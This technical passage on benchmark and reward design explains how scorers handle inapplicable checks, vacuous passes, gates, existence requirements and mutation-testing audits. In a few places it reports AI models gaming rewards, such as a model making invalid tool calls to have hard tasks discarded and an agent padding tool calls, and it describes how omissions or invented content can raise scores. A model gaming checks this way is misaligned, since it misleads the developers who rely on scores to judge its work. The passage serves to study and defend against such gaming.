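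Skipping conditional constraints whose conditions are not triggered affects the benchmark's results. GPT-4o satisfied 58.0% of the plainly stated constraints and 35.1% of the conditional ones that applied. If skipped constraints had counted as passes, and more than about 35% of the conditions had not been triggered, GPT-4o would have scored higher on the conditional constraints than on the plain ones.

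In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) mark each check as pass, fail or not applicable. Their benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in which agents buy, manufacture and invoice goods in business software. The scorer leaves checks that are not applicable out of both the number of passes and the total number of checks. It also saves the status of every check, so readers can later see which ones it left out.

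A check in ERP-Bench can be inapplicable because of the task, as when a task has no invoicing policy, or because of the state in which the agent left the software. In the second case, a check can pass without testing anything. One check printed in the paper loops over the agent's purchase orders and returns false if a price is wrong and true otherwise, so it returns true when there are no purchase orders. But an agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, so some other part of the scorer must keep this result from earning points.

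### Counting a failure

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) has coding agents build software over several rounds of requests. If a fault in a basic requirement makes a constraint impossible to verify, the judge must mark the constraint as not satisfied. The same applies to a feature that users can't reach because an earlier feature is broken, such as a search page behind a broken login page, even if the search page's own code is good.

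ComplexBench, a benchmark of instructions with linked parts, similarly fails every constraint that depends on a failed prerequisite, as *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains. In both benchmarks the model caused the problem, so its score should not benefit.

The drawback is that one fault can lower the score by many points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final project failed to run in 10 of 100 cases, and its average score for working features was 66.5%. If every feature in those ten projects counted as failed, its average on the other 90 projects was about 74%.

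This rule covers faults and does not apply to checks whose conditions never arise. For example, one constraint in MTAC-IFBench requires the agent to back up an existing file before modifying it. The agent sets up the project in the first round, so there may be no existing file to modify. A judge that recorded a failure in that case would penalise an agent that had done nothing wrong.

### Setting the whole score to zero

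A *gate* is a condition that an output must meet before any other check can earn points. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Video-IFBench*, use one for questions about videos that come with constraints on the answer. For each response, the score is

*t × (constraints satisfied / constraints that count)*

where t is 1 if the response addresses the required task and 0 otherwise. A perfectly formatted answer to the wrong question therefore gets 0.

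Some of the instructions branch, giving a different task for each thing that might happen in the video. The researchers wrote them so that exactly one branch fits the video, and the scorer counts only that branch's constraints. This combines a gate with leaving checks out. If the response could select the branch, a model that misunderstood the video could get full marks for following the wrong branch.

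ERP-Bench has two gates for tasks that, according to Rana and Ivanov, would otherwise reward inactivity. In one group of tasks, the agent decides which customer orders to accept, and it gets zero if it leaves all the relevant records untouched. In another, it repairs a production or purchasing plan after a disruption. Part of the score rewards changing the old plan as little as possible. An untouched plan would get the best possible value on that part, so the gate gives zero if the broken plan is still there.

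*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses weights instead of a gate. Models write a document from an outline, and the scorer tests each constraint only against the section it belongs to. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and everything else, including the sections' content, counts for 90%. The researchers say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful content scores close to zero, but that depends on the mix of constraints. One section in their example has four constraints: two on content, one that requires German and one that requires the word "tournament" at least three times. If all four had equal weight, a meaningless German text that repeated the word often enough would get half of that section's points.

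When a constraint applies to a section that is missing and the scorer runs the check on an empty text, the result depends on the wording of the constraint. A requirement that something appear "at least three times" fails, while a limit on the number of emojis passes. A requirement for lower-case letters can pass or fail depending on the code. In Python, `text.islower()` is false for an empty text, but `text == text.lower()` is true. A developer can avoid this by adding a rule that a missing section fails all its constraints.

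### Requiring the thing to be present

An existence requirement changes a check from "if there are lines, their amounts are right" to "the lines are there, and their amounts are right". Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their ledger check this way, using a list of the original transactions that the agent could not alter. For language-model judges, MetaRubric's minimum rule has a similar effect, because a criterion with no coverage receives no credit.

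ERP-Bench contains many such requirements. A typical check specifies a customer, a product and a quantity, and passes only if the software contains a confirmed order for at least that quantity. An agent that creates no orders fails this check instead of making it inapplicable. Checks on customer demand and sales make up 63% of the checks that count towards scores, which helps explain why leaving out inapplicable checks does little harm in this benchmark.

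For a single item, let E be true if the source contains it, A if the output contains it and B if the output gets it right. A complete check is then:

*if E, then A and B; if not E, then not A*

The second half rejects inventions. Without it, the check would accept a discount that is not on the invoice.

### The invoice under the five rules

The next table applies each treatment to the six checks from the opening section. "Fail" counts every inapplicable check as a failure, which is stricter than the rule in MTAC-IFBench. "Gate" gives zero to a record with no lines and otherwise counts vacuous passes. "Presence" requires the two lines, the subtotal and the discount to appear exactly as often as on the source invoice.

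| Output | Pass | Leave out | Fail | Gate | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original invoice** | | | | | |
| Correct answer | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| 35 for 30 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 35 for 30, subtotal left out | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| One invented line, nothing else | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 6/6 | 1/6 |
| Only a discount rate of 1.5 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Empty object | 6/6 | 1/1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
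| **Same invoice without a discount** | | | | | |
| Correct answer, no discount | 6/6 | 5/5 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Invented discount of 0.10 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 |

Excluding checks that do not apply gives the empty object a perfect score, while adding existence requirements based on the invoice gives it 1/6. The gate rejects the empty object, but an object with one made-up line, such as 1 × 1 = 1, passes it and scores 6/6.

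Counting failures works almost as well as existence requirements on the original invoice, but on the invoice without a discount it ranks the record with an invented discount above the correct one. The last column is the only one in which a worse record never scores higher than a better one, though some tie. The complete invented invoice from the opening section still scores 6/6 in that column.

The requirement has to be part of each check. Suppose the developer leaves the six checks unchanged and adds three more for the presence of lines, a subtotal and a discount. The empty object then scores 6/9, or 0.67. The record with the misread amount scores 7/9 with or without the subtotal, because omitting it loses the presence point but gains the point for C3.

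### Who decides whether the check applies

Suppose first that the input alone determines which checks apply. Every response to the same prompt then has the same number of applicable checks, k, out of n. If a response passes s of them, its score is:

| Inapplicable checks | Score |
|---|---|
| count as passes | (s + n − k)/n |
| are left out | s/k |
| count as failures | s/n |

For a given prompt, all three scores increase linearly with s, so they rank the responses identically and, as with Fan and Yoon's offset, give the same GRPO advantages. The choice affects only comparisons between prompts, where leaving the checks out is the best default because a prompt neither gains nor loses points for checks that could never have applied to it.

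If the output determines which checks apply, the model can change k. When inapplicable checks are left out, the score behaves like plain precision, so adding a feature lowers the expected score whenever the model's chance of getting it right is below the record's current score. For example, a record that passes four of five checks scores 0.80, and adding a field that the model gets right 70% of the time lowers the expected score to 0.78. Leaving out inapplicable checks therefore weakens the incentive to omit difficult content but doesn't remove it.

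It also creates an incentive to add easy content. A record that passes four of six checks can raise its score from 0.67 to 0.80 by adding four optional fields that are hard to get wrong, without fixing any of its errors.

Qi and colleagues include constraints that depend on certain words in the input and constraints that apply only if the model uses Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. In the second case, a plain-text reply may be just as good. Counting the check as passed for such a reply is then better than leaving it out, because the denominator stays fixed and correct Markdown scores no higher than plain text. The model may gradually stop using Markdown, because using it can only lose points. If users would miss it, the developer should require it.

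When the output determines whether a check applies, the developer also has to ask whether the task required whatever is missing. For the invoice, the source document shows this. *ExtractBench* similarly uses an answer key, crediting a blank field only if that field is also blank in the key.

It helps to decide which checks apply before the model produces anything. Video-IFBench stores the correct branch in each task, and people have checked the tasks. A judge that decides during scoring whether a condition was met can wrongly decide that a difficult constraint was not triggered, which removes the constraint from the score.

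### What the remedies cost

An existence requirement needs an expected count, and a fixed minimum is often wrong. If the developer requires at least two lines because most invoices have several, a correct record of a one-line invoice fails. A model can also learn to meet the minimum by splitting the line. For example, it can record three units at 20 as two units at 20 and one unit at 20. The amounts still add up to 60, and all six checks pass. Using the actual number of lines on each invoice prevents both problems, but someone has to supply that number.

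Rana and Ivanov reduced that work by generating the instructions, the starting data and the checks from one formal description of each type of task. Describing 29 types took about 40 hours of interviews and reviews with practitioners, and a program then produced the 300 tasks from those descriptions. They warn that if a description is wrong, the scorer will match the instructions perfectly but still misrepresent the business.

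Under an existence requirement, a missing value and a wrong one usually get the same score, so a model loses nothing by guessing. If a wrong value does more damage than a blank, as it may in a payment system, the scorer has to deduct points for wrong values. This deliberately restores some of the incentive to leave values out.

A bonus for presence can lead to padding, as it did with the chemistry agent that kept calling tools until it reached its limit. If each line on the invoice earns a point, ten invented lines earn ten points. Capping the bonus at the number of lines in the source removes the reward for extra lines, but invented lines can still earn points up to the cap.

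Gates can leave a model with too little to learn from. On the most deeply nested instructions in Video-IFBench, the largest Qwen3.5 model addressed the right task 22.2% of the time, even with extended reasoning. If a model had that success rate on each prompt and was trained using groups of eight responses, all eight would score zero in about 13% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. At a success rate of 5%, this would happen in 66% of groups.

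A partial gate preserves more information about performance than a strict one. In ERP-Bench, an agent that breaks any constraint loses the points for cost and record-keeping but still earns up to a quarter of the total, in proportion to the constraints it met. Agents met every constraint in only 25.9% of trials, so a strict gate would have scored almost three quarters of the trials as zero.

### How accessibility testers record the difference

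The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a format for rules that test whether people with disabilities can use a web page. Each rule has an *applicability*, which defines the parts of the page it tests, and *expectations*, which define what must be true of those parts. For example, a rule about text descriptions may apply to every image on a page. If the page has no images, the outcome is "inapplicable". The outcome is "passed" only if there was something to test and it met the expectations.

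Separating what a rule applies to from what it requires makes a common mistake easier to see. The faulty web page checker in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue skipped any image without the attribute that holds its description. Its author had made the required attribute part of what the W3C calls the rule's applicability. If the rule applies to all images, an image without the attribute fails.

For a page as a whole, the W3C's accessibility guidelines count a criterion as satisfied unless the page violates it, so a page with no videos meets the requirement for captions. This is sensible for a standard that doesn't require anyone to publish videos. A site owner could comply by deleting every video, but usually has other reasons to keep them. But a model in training has no incentive to include the content being checked unless the developer builds one into the reward.

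### Choosing a rule

| Situation | What to record | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task rules the check out | Leave it out | A condition in the user's request is not met | A judge misreads the condition |
| The source contains the item, but the output doesn't | Fail | Missing invoice lines | The expected amount is too high |
| Neither the source nor the output contains the item | Pass or leave out, but fail an invented item | An invoice without a discount | Many easy passes raise the total |
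| The task leaves the choice to the model | Pass | Markdown rules for a plain-text reply | The model stops using the option |
| An earlier fault by the model prevents the test | Fail | A page behind a broken login | One fault costs many points |
| The output doesn't attempt the task | Zero for the whole output | An untouched repair plan | Whole groups score zero in training |
| Nothing shows whether the item should be there | "Not applicable", and no reward based on the check | A record scored without its invoice | Omissions go unnoticed |

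## How to find checks that pass on nothing

Before choosing a rule for inapplicable checks, a developer has to find the checks that can pass on missing data. Reading the code seldom reveals them, as the ledger check showed. Scoring outputs with known faults works better, and a developer can do this in four steps.

### Step 1: score the empty output

The auditor scores the empty output and records every check that passes. The empty object passes all six invoice checks. C2 to C6 pass vacuously, so the auditor lists them for repair.

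Trying several nearly empty outputs is useful because they can take different paths through the code. `{"lines": [], "subtotal": 0}` also scores 6/6, but here C3 does apply, because the output has a subtotal, and it passes because the sum of no amounts is zero. A program that looked only for absent preconditions would miss this pass. The auditor should also score a correct record, because a scorer that rejects everything would reject the empty object too. For an agent benchmark, the equivalent of the empty output is a run of the do-nothing agent.

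### Step 2: delete one element at a time

The auditor now deletes one element from a correct record. Every element in the record corresponds to something on the invoice, so each deletion makes the record worse and should lower the score.

| Deleted from the correct record | Checks that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One description | C4 | 5/6 |
| The Ink line | C3 | 5/6 |
| Both lines | C3 | 5/6 |
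| The subtotal | none | **6/6** |
| The discount | none | **6/6** |
| Both lines and the subtotal | none | **6/6** |

The score doesn't fall when the subtotal or the discount is deleted, so C3 and C5 need an existence requirement. The total score is less informative about the checks on lines. Deleting both lines lowers it by a point only because C3 compares the remaining subtotal of 90 with zero, while C2, C4 and C6 pass vacuously. The auditor therefore has to look at each check's result and should also delete elements in pairs. A record with ten elements has 45 pairs, which a program can score quickly.

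Running the same test on a faulty record shows how much a model could gain by deleting its mistakes. The record with 35 in place of 30 scores 4/6. Deleting the Ink line raises the score to 5/6, and deleting the subtotal as well raises it to 6/6. Fan and Yoon's deletion test applies the same method to language-model judges by deleting sentences.

### Step 3: log how often each check applies

The first two steps show which checks can pass vacuously, and a log shows how often they do. Suppose a model processes 200 invoices with these results:

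| Check | Passes, all records | Applicable in the output | Applicable on the invoice | Passes where applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2: line amounts | 94% | 196 | 200 | 184/196 (94%) |
| C3: subtotal | 97% | 60 | 180 | 54/60 (90%) |
| C5: discount rate | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10/10 (100%) |

The log shows that the model left out at least 120 subtotals and got a tenth of the rest wrong, although the pass rates alone make it seem better at subtotals than at line amounts. For C5, the model omitted no discounts, but ten passes are compatible with a true failure rate of about a quarter, so the benchmark needs more invoices with discounts.

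*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether the simulated tools in agent benchmarks behave as documented, and reports how many of its checks could not be graded. Each documented behavior became a clause, and a program called the tool and compared the state before and after the call. If no call reached a state in which the program could grade a clause, it recorded the clause as "untestable". This happened for 96 of 180 clauses on τ²-bench (53%), 11 of 60 on seven AgentDojo tools (18%) and 4 of 27 on MM-ToolSandbox (15%). A tool counts as conforming if at least one of its clauses was testable and none failed, so the verdicts alone do not show that more than half of the τ²-bench clauses went ungraded.

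An audit needs such a log for its own cases too. Bhardwaj and colleagues first used a program that could run only one kind of check and returned nothing for the others, so 24 tasks were missing from every count. After they fixed this, 84 of 233 test cases came back as "could not run", because some checkers reported an empty or malformed file as their own failure. The error rate looked perfect because those cases were left out of the denominator.

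### What property-based testing does with untested cases

Software testers have handled inapplicable cases for decades. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property, such as "if an invoice has a discount, the total is less than the subtotal", and a tool tests it on random inputs. QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that made the method popular, gives each trial one of three results: true, false or nothing. If the precondition fails (here, if the invoice has no discount), QuickCheck records "nothing", much like de Finetti's "void", and counts the trial as discarded.

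By default, a QuickCheck property must pass 100 times to succeed. If QuickCheck discards 1,000 inputs first, it stops, prints "Gave up!" with the number of passes, and does not count the run as a success. A property therefore usually succeeds only if more than about 9% of the random inputs meet the precondition. In Python, Hypothesis also replaces discarded cases instead of counting them, so a test limited to even numbers runs about 200 times to get 100 cases. Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* explains that the tool fails a test when too few examples meet the assumption, to guard against assumptions that are stricter than the programmer intended.

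Discarding cases can also skew the mix of those that remain. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) warns that a tool may discard some kinds of case much more often than others. For example, if a property applies only to invoices whose lines all have different descriptions, long invoices will rarely qualify, and most trials will use short ones. *Beginner's Luck* (2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to write a generator that produces only inputs that meet the precondition. The programmer then has to express the same condition twice, as a test and as a generator.

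Unless the programmer declares the precondition that the list has at least one line, QuickCheck counts a pass for "every line has a price" on an empty list. Its first trial uses size zero, which makes the list empty. To catch this, the programmer can require that, say, 90% of trials have at least one line. With strict checking turned on, the property fails for "insufficient coverage" if too few trials do.

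A benchmark can copy most of this by recording a third result, setting a minimum number of applicable cases for each check, and reporting "too few cases" below that number. With a minimum of 30, C5 in the example above would get no pass rate. A training reward shouldn't copy the discards, though, because a model, unlike random inputs, changes in response to them. Cursor found this when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on hard tasks.

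### Step 4: damage correct outputs and count both kinds of error

Deletion is only one way to damage an output. *Mutation testing* applies many kinds of change systematically, and each changed output is a *mutant*. Some changes make the output wrong and others leave it correct, which gives two error rates:

*false-accept rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs*

*false-reject rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs*

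The next table compares three versions of the invoice scorer, which accepts a record only if it passes all six checks. The second version always requires lines, a subtotal and a discount. The third requires them as often as they appear on the source invoice. Errors are in bold.

| Change | Record is | Original | Always required | As on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink amount 35 for 30 | wrong | reject | reject | reject |
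| Ink line repeated | wrong | reject | reject | reject |
| Subtotal deleted | wrong | **accept** | reject | reject |
| Ink line and subtotal deleted | wrong | **accept** | reject | reject |
| Everything deleted | wrong | **accept** | reject | reject |
| Prices, amounts and subtotal times ten | wrong | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** |
| Lines in the other order | correct | accept | accept | accept |
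| 60 written as 60.0 | correct | accept | accept | accept |
| Discount removed from invoice and record | correct | accept | **reject** | accept |
| Ink line repeated on invoice and record, subtotal 120 | correct | **reject** | **reject** | **reject** |
| **False accepts** | | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **False rejects** | | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

The two repaired versions are equally good on false accepts, but the false rejects show that one of them penalises faithful records. The false rejects also reveal an unrelated fault in C6, which rejects an invoice that really lists the same item twice.

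A scorer can achieve a low false-accept rate by rejecting nearly everything. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write scorers for agent tasks and tested the scorers on 4,993 solutions. The scorers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. On tasks graded by the final state, GPT-5.6-sol's scorers accepted none of the solutions designed to cheat, and only 23.0% of the correct ones. Yin and colleagues therefore rank models by the percentage of correct solutions accepted plus the percentage of wrong ones rejected, minus 100. A scorer that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 0. The three invoice scorers get 8, 33 and 58.

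Yin and colleagues also damage the checks themselves. If an auditor removes one check from a scorer and no verdict changes, the mutants didn't test that check. The ten changes above are a poor set by this standard, because removing any check except C6 from the original scorer changes no verdict. For instance, the misread amount still fails C3 when C2 is removed. The auditor needs mutants that fail only one check, such as a discount rate of 1.5 for C5 or a subtotal of 91 for C3.

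### Damage designed without sight of the checks

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the 47 faults in their shipped catalogue of 69 agent tasks by mutation testing. They describe all 47 as vacuous, but their breakdown covers more than that:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted damaged work | 20 |
| Still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported "could not run" instead of rejecting the work | 11 |
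| Rejected correct work | 2 |

At most 34 of these can be vacuous passes, since the other 13 accepted nothing. A separate scan of their own test suite found that 14 of 2,811 test functions (0.5%) were vacuous.

The mutants came from two sources that had no access to the checks. If the author of a check also designs the damage, the damage will consist of mistakes the author already had in mind, which the check probably catches. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore wrote a program that damages files mechanically. An automatic test stops the software build if this program imports a check, reads a checker's code, treats a task differently because of its name or starts another program. The researchers also gave five AI agents a task's instructions and a finished piece of work, and asked for edits that followed the instructions literally but defeated their purpose. These edits exposed 16 faults, including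 four in a task that the mechanical damage couldn't cover because the task's requirement linked two files.

An auditor has to label each damaged output "wrong" or "correct" by the type of damage, not by the check's verdict. If the auditor assumes that any damage the check didn't notice was harmless and discards it, the false-accept rate will always be zero. Labels based on the type of damage can still be mistaken. One agent changed a quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labeled the result wrong, but the check was right to accept it.

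These precautions are limited because the same team wrote the tasks, the checks and the mechanical damage. Tests of the code can't detect whether a programmer's memory of one influenced how they wrote another.

### From no false accepts to 23.3%

Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the faults and ran the mutants again. They then left the repaired checks unchanged and tried a new family of mutations.

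| | Original mutations | New mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval | up to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The original mechanical damage emptied a file or replaced its contents with blank space or filler text, which destroyed the structure along with the content. The new mutations kept the structure, leaving JSON keys with empty values, headings with no text below them, and functions with no code. Ten of the 14 false accepts were vacuous passes on emptied collections. For example, the check "every dataset's licence is on the allowed list" passes when there are no datasets. Another three were documents with headings and no text. The team had already fixed this fault in the checker for operations manuals, but not in three similar checkers.

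The limit of 1.8% was calculated correctly, but it applies only to the kind of damage that guided the repairs. Testing another thousand mutants of that kind would have lowered the limit further without exposing any of the 14 faults. A result of zero after repairs therefore shows only that the audit's own mutations no longer expose any faults. To learn more, the auditor has to freeze the checks and try a different kind of damage.

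The third scorer in the table above rejects every deletion from the invoice. But if the auditor keeps both lines and their descriptions and sets every number to zero, the record passes all six checks, because 0 × 0 = 0, the subtotal matches, and a rate of 0 is allowed. These checks are weak rather than vacuously satisfied, and no deletion would have revealed the weakness.

The 23.3% depends on the new mutations, just as the zero depended on the old ones, so it isn't a general error rate either. The raw count was 21 false accepts among 67 mutants, but a review found that seven of the 21 were mislabelled, and removing them leaves 14 of 60. For example, emptying the functions in a test file removes any forbidden pauses, so the file meets a rule against pauses. The 23.3% may be slightly too low, because Bhardwaj and colleagues report reviewing only the accepted mutants, and any mislabelled ones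 among the other 46 would still be in the denominator.

These figures all come from a team that measured its own system on tasks it chose, so they don't show how common vacuous checks are elsewhere. The method also can't find self-attestation, because the mutations alter the agent's work, not the software that reads it.

### What automated benchmark audits catch

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. These problems include tests that accept trivially wrong outputs, which would include vacuous passes, but the paper groups such tests with overly strict tests and wrong answer keys and gives no separate rate for them.

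The audit catches many real faults but not all. The auditing system, running on Opus 4.6 with access to recorded agent runs, found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently fixed, or 17 counting partial matches. In a manual review of 56 major findings from the main audit, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. Most of the 168 benchmarks were audited only by reading the task files, the method least suited to finding a check that looks right on every line.

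Running the scorers gives more specific results. Yin and colleagues screened 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 because of faults in the original materials. In 39 of the 45, the scorer could treat missing evidence as success:

- In 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, it counted skipped tests as passes.
- In one Terminal-Bench task, it took a browser's failure to start as proof that a web page had triggered no alert.
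- In three SWE-bench tasks, it misread the test output and gave full credit when the number of tests was zero, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

These 35 tasks are 15% of those screened, but all of them are affected by the same fault in one program that reads test results, so the rate is weak evidence about other benchmarks.

Audits can also fail to exercise their own checks. Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted faults into benchmark tools, and their checker missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, a clause covered the fault, but no test call exposed it.
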